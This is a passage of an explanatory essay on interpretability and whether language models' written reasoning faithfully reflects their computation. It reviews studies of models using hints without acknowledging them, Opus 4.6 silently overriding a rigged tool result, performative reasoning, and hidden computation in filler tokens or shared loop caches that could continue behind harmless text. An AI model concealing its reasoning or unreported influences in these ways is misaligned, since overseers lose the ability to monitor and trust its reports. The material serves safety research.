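Someone who only wants to know what a model has computed so far may not need to understand the whole mechanism. The easiest way to find out is the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to a vector from a middle layer. It might return "Texas" partway through the Dallas question. The method works because every layer adds to the same running total, so an early version of the total often approximates the final one. But it can only rank single tokens, so its output can't express an idea such as "the user is probably not a native English speaker".

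Other tools explain vectors in sentences. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's vectors. Methods like this learn from examples with known answers, which researchers have only for a narrow range of cases. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without such examples. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy describes a vector in words, and the other is trained to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what a vector encodes, so the researchers treat a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

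They score reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average vector)

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect. Training the copies on summaries of the text that led up to each vector brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. So even the best descriptions leave out at least a fifth of the variation in the vectors.

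The score doesn't measure how much of a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what the descriptions said about the text the model had read and found a substantial rate of false details, which training did not reduce. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. On a classification test with known answers, training raised the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy only from 83% to 86%.

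NLA descriptions have still exposed reasoning that models left out of their text. In one test, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already calculated 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for the 92 in the tool's result.

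The researchers also tested whether a description captures something the model uses. Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, and the description of its vector mentioned a plan to end with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's vector. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts. The other attempts may have failed because the plan had more influence at a different layer. Each NLA in the study reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way up, so it could miss a result that matters mainly elsewhere in a deep network.

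Descriptions trained for reconstruction might also contain a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule under which such text would still count as opaque if a model passed its own reasoning through it, but that doesn't affect using an NLA to inspect a model from outside.

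### Are single neurons readable after all?

Circuit tracing uses a replacement network because researchers came to believe that the real network's neurons were too muddled to use. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a history of this idea, mentions a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons seemed to respond to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence.

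Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed V shape. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its response. Cammarata thinks neurons often acquire extra meanings by extending one they already have. For example, a language neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

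| Model | Neurons with one main meaning | How Cammarata counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | 1.7% | Neurons that automated tools could interpret |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | About 70% | Random sample of 500 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | About 90% | Preliminary audit, with positive and negative activations counted separately |

In Qwen3-32B, another 7% or so had two related meanings, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. The model, the tools and the standard all changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a rise from 1.7% to about 70% in a single model, so better tools and a different standard must account for that rise.

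Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed. He also worries that a neuron for pointed objects, for example, might do something quite different when another neuron is active too. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and so about 47 billion pairs, and labeling every neuron would not explain what the pairs do. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* describes concepts that seem to need several dimensions at once. For instance, models arrange the days of the week in a loop, which a single neuron can't represent.

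Independent evidence shows that neurons are useful for tracing. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, a widely used way of extracting features. They then built a method for tracing circuits from neurons. A year earlier, Ameisen and colleagues had found that their features beat neurons on every measure, but they used a different kind of feature and set weak neuron activations to zero.

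If neurons prove good enough, researchers could trace the actual network and avoid the reconstruction errors that build up across the layers of a replacement model. That would remove one of the strongest reasons to expect depth to make a network harder to interpret. Cammarata also reports that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. In his figures, Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, is more readable than GPT-2 XL, which has 48. The models also differ in width and training data, and he counted differently for each, so the figures can't show that depth helps, but they make it hard to argue that a deeper network must have more confusing parts.

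### Is a shallower network simpler?

Explaining each part separately is not enough, because the parts interact. Elhage and colleagues point out that two attention heads in different layers can act together as a "virtual head". For example, if one head finds the subject of a clause and the other finds the previous clause, together they can find the subject of the previous clause. The number of ordinary heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of triples with the cube.

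Whether that is a strong case for fewer layers depends on how the width changes. The table compares a deep model with two shallow ones, assuming every head is the same size and the rest of each layer widens to match.

| Model | Relative parameters | Heads | Possible pairs | Possible triples | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 layers of 16 heads | 1 | 768 | 288,768 | 71 million | 48 |
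| 12 layers of 32 heads | 1 | 384 | 67,584 | 7 million | 12 |
| 12 layers of 64 heads | 4 | 768 | 270,336 | 58 million | 12 |

With the same number of parameters, the shallow model has half as many heads and far fewer combinations. But it would probably be less capable, judging by Ye and colleagues' word problems, where a 20-layer model did better than a wide 4-layer model with twice as many parameters. If developers compensate by making the shallow model wider, as in the last row, it has almost as many short combinations as the deeper model and lacks only the long chains. How much easier that makes it to interpret depends on how often models use long chains. In the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that removing all the virtual heads made little difference, though they suspected that such heads matter more in larger models.

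Width adds another difficulty because a wide layer can run many processes at once, and an explanation has to cover all of them. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that when Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum with varying precision. The pathways combine only near the end to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept its estimate of the size. But suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92, so even for a simple sum the explanation got one of the two results wrong.

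A shallow model also has to run more often. An attribution graph explains the choice of one token, so an answer with 10,000 written tokens would need 10,000 graphs, or millions of nodes at a few hundred per graph. The number of internal states to read also grows with the number of tokens. A 12-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens produces 120,000 vectors, one per layer for each token, while a 48-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens produces 48,000. Many tokens are routine and need no explanation, but researchers would still have to identify them.

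As in the locker example, however, every pass uses the same weights, so one explanation could in principle cover all 10,000. (The same is true of the repeated layers in a looped transformer.) Such an explanation couldn't depend on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to produce one by calculating the fixed connections between features. Many of the strongest connections were meaningless because they linked features that are never active at the same time. When the researchers looked only at features involved in adding two-digit numbers, most connections made sense, and the resulting circuit applied to sums in general. For most other tasks, they found the connections hard to understand. So far, researchers can benefit from the reuse of weights mainly in narrow tasks with a clear structure.

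None of these experiments varied depth while holding ability fixed. Elhage and colleagues' models gained abilities with each layer, and Cammarata's models differed in almost every respect. Ameisen and colleagues' two models were no better matched, and they provide mixed evidence. The replacement fitted the 18-layer model more closely, with an average error of 11.5% against 21.7% for Haiku, even though Haiku's replacement had three times as many features. But the researchers chose Haiku to illustrate addition because its patterns were clearer.

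*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports a controlled comparison for a different design choice, the function each neuron applies to its input. Changing this function raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain from 35% to 60%, and the models performed as well as before, though the change may have made some other features harder to find. To test depth in the same way, researchers could train a deep model and a shallow one to equal accuracy, let the shallow one write as much as it needs, and compare how many complete answers they can explain for each.

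## How much the written steps reveal

Because written reasoning is easy to read, many researchers treat it as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that build on chain of thought also present it as a way to interpret the model. Whether it can serve that purpose depends on its faithfulness, which is how closely the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

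### Needed and decorative text

A model needs written steps only when the task is too hard for its layers to solve without them. Otherwise, the steps are decorative. If both models in the locker example write four numbers for the twelve-slip problem, the shallow model needs all four, but the deep model needs only the last. On harder problems, even the deep model needs some text. With 64 slips, it needs 6 numbers, while the shallow model needs 22.

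Written steps can be accurate even if the model doesn't use them to reach its answer. The deep model might write 18, 5 and 84 because its layers did compute those locker numbers. But a mistake in the written numbers need not affect its answer, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if the model relied on them.

The number of steps a real task requires isn't given, and nobody knows exactly how many steps a large model can do in one pass. Researchers therefore change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes too.

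### Four tests from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed four such tests at Anthropic. They mostly used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged only four sentences.

- **Truncation:** They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left.
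- **Mistakes:** They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and had the model continue from there.
- **Paraphrase:** A language model that had not seen the question reworded the start of the reasoning, and the original model continued from the new wording.
- **Filler:** They replaced all of the reasoning with rows of dots.

One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the answer choices, and chose 4.67%. The written number clearly influenced the answer.

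The table shows how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Changed after truncation | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
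| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 11% | 20% | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 7% | 15% | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 5% | 11% | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model relied most on its text for algebra and logic, the two subjects where it did worst without writing. On the easiest science questions, it nearly always gave the same answer however the text was altered. But relying on the text did not always help. Reasoning changed many answers on LogiQA and raised accuracy by only one point, and it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag.

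Paraphrasing the written steps hardly affected accuracy, so the model probably wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. Putting dots in their place didn't help on any of the eight sets, which suggests that the model benefited from the content of its reasoning, not just from having more tokens to compute over.

### Smaller models relied more on their text, up to a point

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They measured how often each model's answer after reasoning differed from its answer without reasoning. The model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of the eight sets, and more often than any other model on six. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and the researchers suspect that these models were not capable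 enough to use it.

Lanham and colleagues checked the pattern on sums of 2 to 16 numbers, where they could control the difficulty. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, and so did models of any given size on easier sums. The researchers conclude that people who want faithful reasoning may have to use a model less capable than the best available.

This is early evidence that readers can learn more from a smaller model's text, but it doesn't establish that, for two reasons. The researchers varied the total number of parameters, so the result could come from width or knowledge as well as depth. They also measured whether the reasoning affected the answer, not whether it accurately described the computation. They acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out what the model was doing internally.

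nostalgebraist's *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) raises a further problem with the mistakes test. Suppose someone makes a model write that everyone in France speaks Italian and then asks which language is most common in Paris. The test counts the answer "French" as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, though it is correct and the model would never have written the false sentence itself. Larger models find more questions this easy, so they will score worse even if their own reasoning is just as honest. The essay also points out that the text and the answer may both come from the same earlier computation. In that case the text could be an accurate record even though deleting it changes nothing.

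### Finding the answer before the text gives it

In the later paper *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model to see when its answer became available. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's internal vectors at any point in its reasoning. They compared the probes with a second language model that read only the text and reported whether the reasoning had reached an answer. They also interrupted the first model partway through its reasoning and made it answer.

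They mainly studied DeepSeek's R1 and the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. On exam questions from MMLU, the probes could often predict the answer from the first step, long before the reader of the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance, and their accuracy rose gradually along with the reader's.

In one history question, the probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. In a programming question, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 began to discuss how Python 3 differs, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

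Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning in the history question performative. A reader who took the text literally would wrongly conclude that the model was undecided. But a predictable answer doesn't prove that the text did nothing, since the model might have used the extra steps as a check that found no problem.

The researchers repeated the MMLU test on smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. Probes could predict the larger models' answers earlier. In smaller models, the text and the probes gave more similar results, particularly in the first half of the reasoning. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' result for models with 13 billion parameters or more.

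But the number of layers does not explain the pattern. The models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters both have 28 layers, yet the smaller model's probe started near chance while the larger model's did much better. The models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters range from 28 to 64 layers, but their results were largely similar. This is probably because MMLU mostly tests recall. A larger model can answer at once because it has learned more facts, and extra layers help little when there is no long chain of steps to follow. A task like the lockers would be a better test of depth.

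### Following an error is not the same as needing the text

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how the effect of planted errors depends on difficulty. They took solutions that had led a model to the right answer, altered one step, removed everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then followed the error to a wrong answer.

| Model | Layers | Grade-school maths | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) |
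|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model | 28 | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The task mattered much more than the kind of error. When the researchers changed a number in Gemma's solutions to grade-school problems, Gemma reached a wrong answer 3.9% of the time. On a harder arithmetic task, the same change led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on every set and also followed more errors, which suggests that the effect depends on how hard the task is for the particular model.

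Some of the figures are uncertain. In a random sample of the BIG-Bench Hard results, human reviewers found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% by the automatic labels. The order of the three sets stayed the same.

The results also don't vary consistently with depth. DeepSeek's model has the fewest layers and followed the fewest errors overall. Jia and Mu suggest that it learned to check its work during training. A model that notices and corrects a mistake in its text is still using the text, so following few errors doesn't show that a model ignored what it wrote.

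A high score also doesn't show that the layers were unable to compute the answer without written steps. Among the MMLU subjects, Gemma followed the planted error in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on "global facts", which tests recall of things like population statistics. Writing more steps would not supply a missing statistic. Gemma probably followed the error because it had no firm answer of its own. The text influenced the answer, but it didn't serve the same function as the shallow model's numbers in the locker problem.

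To tell whether text makes up for missing depth, researchers therefore need tasks that are hard because they take many steps. Lanham and colleagues' addition problems come closer to meeting this need than exam questions do, and larger models depended less on written steps for these problems too.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Other tests add something to the question instead of changing the reasoning. In a typical version, described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), researchers put a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" before a question that the model would otherwise answer differently. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

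A model's written steps often leave out information it used to reach its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, tested models trained to reason at length. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), when those models used a hint, they often acknowledged it less than 20% of the time, though the rate was much higher in some settings. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that comparison covered only hints that invite the model to agree with someone's opinion.

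Checking whether the written reasoning mentions the hint is a rough test of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning.

A hint like the professor's is also very easy to use. The model can take in "the answer is B" in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write anything about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether harder hints leave more evidence in the text. METR took maths questions that a model had failed in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

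METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email containing a puzzle about a donkey that eats 3 inches of pasta and leaves 8, followed by a reply with an instruction to add 4 to the solution. The model had to work out 8 + 3 = 11 and then 11 + 4 = 15. For each clue, METR estimated how likely the model was to find the answer without writing. This estimate directly measures how difficult the clue is relative to one forward pass, and it can differ between models for the same clue.

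METR judged the reasoning by two standards. The strict standard required the model to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepted reasoning that showed every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it saw 8 and 2 multiplied in a dream, gets 16, and adds 7 to reach 23. This reasoning fails the strict standard because it gives a false source for the numbers, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation.

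Even on hard clues, the models were unreliable by the strict standard, but they almost never failed the relaxed one when they needed to write to use the clue. Among 21,272 solutions with such clues, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. Needing to write made the models show how they used the clue, but they still didn't reliably say they had one.

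METR also had OpenAI's o3 model read the question and the reasoning, without the clue, and decide whether the solution had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the solutions that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues that the models could use without written reasoning. When the answer to a very hard problem appears with no real derivation, o3 can probably infer that the solution used a clue.

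At these rates, o3's flags would be less reliable if clue use were rare. If 10 of 1,000 solutions used a clue, o3 would catch nearly all 10 and wrongly flag about 38 others, so roughly four in five flags would be false. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and it acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

### Tokens as stored state

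Levy and colleagues explain how text can be essential to an answer and still explain it poorly. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write only what the next interval requires, perhaps in a private shorthand. The board would hold everything needed to continue, but not the thinking that went on between words.

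They also give a mathematical example. A program calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, and adds each one to a list that it reads before calculating the next. To reach 42, it first writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. It needs every one of those numbers, because 42 is

(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

But the list doesn't show this formula.

How serious this is depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader cannot find the formula in the list but can see whether the program had reached 14. METR asked the second kind of question, about whether and how a model used a clue, and found that it could usually tell from the text. This is compatible with Levy and colleagues' view. METR itself suggests treating written reasoning as a scratchpad that the model uses for hard tasks, not as a narrative of its thinking.

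The two uses of the text can also conflict. The most efficient notes for the next pass may be too compressed for a person to follow, and a full explanation would use tokens that the computation doesn't need. Levy and colleagues leave open whether training on human language is enough to keep the notes in ordinary words. They also cite *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study of small transformers, as evidence that models can learn to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer accurately.

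nostalgebraist's essay makes the case for reading the text anyway, by comparing it with the tools for interpreting vectors. Unlike the features those tools return, written reasoning is the actual input to the next pass, so it involves no approximation, and it is already in English. If researchers invented a tool that did as much for the inside of the network, nostalgebraist argues, they would call it a breakthrough, even if its output were sometimes misleading.

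### When the words don't matter

A model can also learn to benefit from text whose words carry no information, as Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). Lanham and colleagues had found no sign of this in 2023. Pfau's team trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum.

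Take the items 01, 10, 73 and 27, and add the first digits and the second digits separately. The last three items give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. Both sums end in zero, so the answer is yes. The model can solve the problem by using a row of dots in this way:

1. At each dot, one layer adds a different pair of items. The dot for 10 and 73 stores 83.
2. At the same dot, the next layer looks for a third item that brings both digits to zero, and finds 27.
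3. At the answer, the model checks whether any dot has found a match.

The model solved every problem with the dots but did poorly on longer lists without them, even after five times as much training. The dots gave it more positions for computation, and the vectors at those positions held the results.

Dots can't replace written steps in general, because the model writes the same dot whatever it has just computed, so the dot carries no result back to the bottom layer. In the locker problem, dots could give the shallow model working space for doubling, but it would have to write down a number to go further.

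The skill was also hard to learn. Pfau and colleagues had to train the model on written solutions that listed the sums of pairs in a fixed order. The model could then calculate these sums in parallel. It did not learn to use the dots from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning.

Some recent models benefit from filler without any such training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 models answer either immediately or after counting from 1 to 100. Counting raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46% to 57% on nested arithmetic and from 72% to 82% on multiplying four-digit numbers. Several other models gained on only one task, and a few did not gain at all. These gains were small compared with those from real written reasoning.

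It is unclear how the benefit of filler changes with model size. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on exam and science questions, with smaller models generally gaining more than larger ones. Filler may also help for reasons other than extra computation. In one test by Baherwani and colleagues, filler still raised accuracy when the researchers stopped the filler positions from attending to the question, so the model could not have used those positions to work on the problem.

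Brauer and colleagues found clearer evidence of hidden calculation. They gave two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, linked equations that had to be solved in order. Filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. With the logit lens, the researchers could see intermediate values in the vectors above the dots. In a related test, they replaced the stored vectors at the dots with those from a different question. The model then gave the other question's answer about 13% of the time, so it was using what those positions held.

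Brauer and colleagues also compared the dots with ordinary written reasoning on the same equations. With dots, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared in the vectors just before the model wrote it, so for this task at least, a reader could follow the intermediate results by reading the text. With dots, the researchers needed access to the model's vectors and a second language model to interpret the output, and they recovered between 82% and 94% of the intermediate values.

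Ordinary sentences can presumably serve as filler too. Pfau and colleagues point out that the filler could be a repeated question or a passage of dummy text. A model might therefore do worse if researchers deleted a paragraph of its reasoning, even if its meaning played no part in the answer. To detect this, researchers would also have to replace the paragraph with irrelevant text of the same length, as He and colleagues did in their experiments on shuffles.

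### More to read

A longer chain of thought reveals more only if the extra text contains results that the model used. The shallow model's 22 numbers for the 64-slip problem are such results, but another 200 tokens confirming the answer would add almost nothing.

Boppana and colleagues' probes roughly show how much text R1 writes after its answer becomes predictable. When they stopped R1 as soon as a probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. On the graduate-level questions, where the reasoning was mostly genuine, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and halved the tokens, so even there a reader could often skip a large part of the reasoning.

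However, the reader would have to know which part. Expressions of doubt help somewhat. In MMLU answers where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, R1 changed direction or reconsidered about half as often per step as in its other answers. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between an individual "wait" and a nearby change in the probe's prediction, so these words are a better guide to a whole answer than to a single step.

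Skimming for the conclusion is also risky, because the first steps in a long text can matter most and are the furthest from the answer. In Jia and Mu's experiments, Gemma followed a planted error to a wrong answer 41% of the time when at least nine steps remained, and 20% when only one or two did. Part of the difference comes from harder questions having longer solutions.

Longer written reasoning also gives a model more chances to drift from ordinary language, especially when training rewards only the final answer. Baherwani and colleagues cite work by Ramji and colleagues (2026), who deliberately used reinforcement learning to train models to reason in an abstract language that people can't interpret, partly because it takes fewer tokens. nostalgebraist expects ordinary models to keep using human language unless training gives them a strong reason not to, since they already reason very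 well in it.

Illegible text is an ambiguous warning sign. It might be a compact code that the model depends on, filler that helps only by taking up space, or leftover text that the model ignores. Replacing it with dots would help distinguish these cases. If accuracy falls, the model was using information that the reader can't see. If accuracy falls only when the dots are removed too, the text helped only by taking up space. For reasoning text in general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend actively searching for questions about the model's reasoning that a reader can't answer from the text.

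A shallower model might be more prone to this drift. Its answers depend more on what it writes, so training that rewards correct answers is more likely to reshape the text. The same training would have less effect on text that rarely changes whether an answer is right. The shallow model's 22 numbers would be more informative than the deep model's 6 as long as they kept their ordinary meaning, but they would also be more likely to lose it.

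## Architectures that add depth without adding words

An ordinary transformer can pass a result from its top layer back to its bottom layer only by writing a token. Some newer designs can also pass back vectors, so even a model with few layers can carry out a long chain of steps while showing little or none of it in its text.

The table compares four of them by what the model passes on and what makes its opaque serial depth grow.

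| Design | What the model passes on | Form | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | The result of one loop, to the start of the next | One vector per position | The number of loops |
| Continuous latent reasoning | The top layer's result, in place of a token | One vector per step | The number of latent steps |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The top layer's result, alongside the token | A token and a vector | The length of the generated text |
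| Text diffusion | A draft of a whole block of text | A token and a vector per position | The number of revisions, if nobody can read the drafts |

The shallow model from the locker example has 12 layers and follows three slips per pass, so it has to write 18, 5 and 84 before it reaches 27. If it looped its layers four times, it could write 27 straight away. With continuous latent reasoning, it could hold the three intermediate numbers in three vectors and then write 27. As a full-bandwidth transformer, it would still write three tokens before the answer, but they could be any words, because the vectors beside them could carry the numbers. A diffusion model could reach 27 by revising a draft four times, and the drafts might or might not contain the other numbers. Each version would run through 48 layers, like the deep model, without having to write down intermediate results that a reader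 could check.

### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped transformer called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two opening layers convert the text into vectors, four shared layers run repeatedly, and two closing layers turn the result into token probabilities. If *P* stands for the opening layers, *R* for the shared ones and *C* for the closing ones, the model computes

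*e* = *P*(text)

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for each loop *i* from 1 to *r*

probabilities = *C*(*s*ᵣ)

The starting state *s*₀ consists of random numbers. Each loop receives the state from the previous loop and the converted text *e*. Receiving *e* each time keeps the process stable. With *r* loops, the computation runs through 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers, so 32 loops give 132 layers, although the model has only eight distinct ones.

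Sheffield and colleagues' formula for ordinary transformers gives eight layers of this width an NLS depth of about 650 on a text of 4,096 tokens, and 132 layers a depth of about 10,700. Both figures are below 17,000, which no open model that reasons in writing exceeded in their survey. A looped model is therefore not necessarily deeper than a large ordinary one, but its operator can change its depth after training by changing the number of loops.

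The model also has to learn to use the loops. In one failed training run, Huginn learned to ignore the state from the previous loop and did no better with 32 loops than with one. In the successful run, it solved 34.8% of grade-school maths problems with 32 loops and written steps, and none with a single loop. Part of that gap may exist because the model rarely trained with so few loops. For a fairer comparison, Geiping and colleagues trained another model from the start with a single pass through the shared layers. After the same amount of training, that model solved 1.8% of the problems and the looped model solved 9.0%.

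Other developers loop the whole stack of layers. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a pair of models that make up to four passes through all their layers. The larger model has 48 layers, so a token can go through up to 192 layer steps. After each pass, a small component called an exit gate estimates whether to stop, so easy tokens can take fewer passes. The two models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most of the benchmarks tested. In controlled tests, looping did not let the model store more facts per parameter, but it made the model much better at combining facts, a task where extra consecutive steps should help.

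Nanbeige LLM Lab's *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small commercial model that makes only two passes through its layers. The developers found that more passes improved the model only slightly and made training much slower and less stable. Looping doubles this model's depth, whereas it multiplies Huginn's by more than 16.

### When loops share a cache

The number of loops limits a model's hidden reasoning only if each new token starts from shallow information. In an ordinary transformer, the key-value cache keeps separate entries for each layer, and a layer reads only its own entries from earlier positions. The simplest looped model also keeps separate entries for each loop, so the first loop at a new token reads what the first loop produced at earlier tokens. With this cache, no hidden chain in Huginn can be longer than 132 layers, however much text the model writes.

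This takes a lot of memory. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains, the cache grows in proportion to the number of loops, which makes many of these designs impractical on small devices. Geiping and colleagues therefore tried giving each shared layer a fixed number of slots and reusing them. With 16 slots, the 17th loop overwrites the entry from the first. This lets a result travel from token to token without passing through the text:

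1. At one token, a result goes through 16 loops, and the 17th loop stores it in the slot that belonged to the first.
2. At the next token, the first loop reads that slot and passes the result on to later loops.
3. After 16 more loops, the model stores the updated result in the same slot, where the following token can read it.

Each new token adds 16 loops of four layers to the longest possible chain. After 1,000 tokens, the chain could be about 64,000 layers long, though no token took more than 32 loops. By the same formula as before, each token adds about 5,200 to the NLS depth. In fewer than 400 tokens, the total would pass Fabien Roger's proposed limit, which comes to about two million.

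The chain lengthens only when the model processes tokens one after another. It normally processes a prompt all at once, so every position finishes its first loop before any position reaches its 17th. The danger is therefore in long generated answers, where the model could write harmless filler while continuing the calculation in the cache.

Only some ways of saving memory have this effect. For a model shaped like Huginn, the table shows what the first loop at a new token would read from an earlier token that ran for 32 loops.

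| Cache rule | Loop whose entry the new token reads first | Layers added to the chain per token |
|---|---|---|
| One slot for each loop | 1 | 0 |
| Same loop, or the last one available | 1 | 0 |
| 16 slots, reused | 17 | 64 |
| One slot, overwritten by every loop | 32 | 124 |

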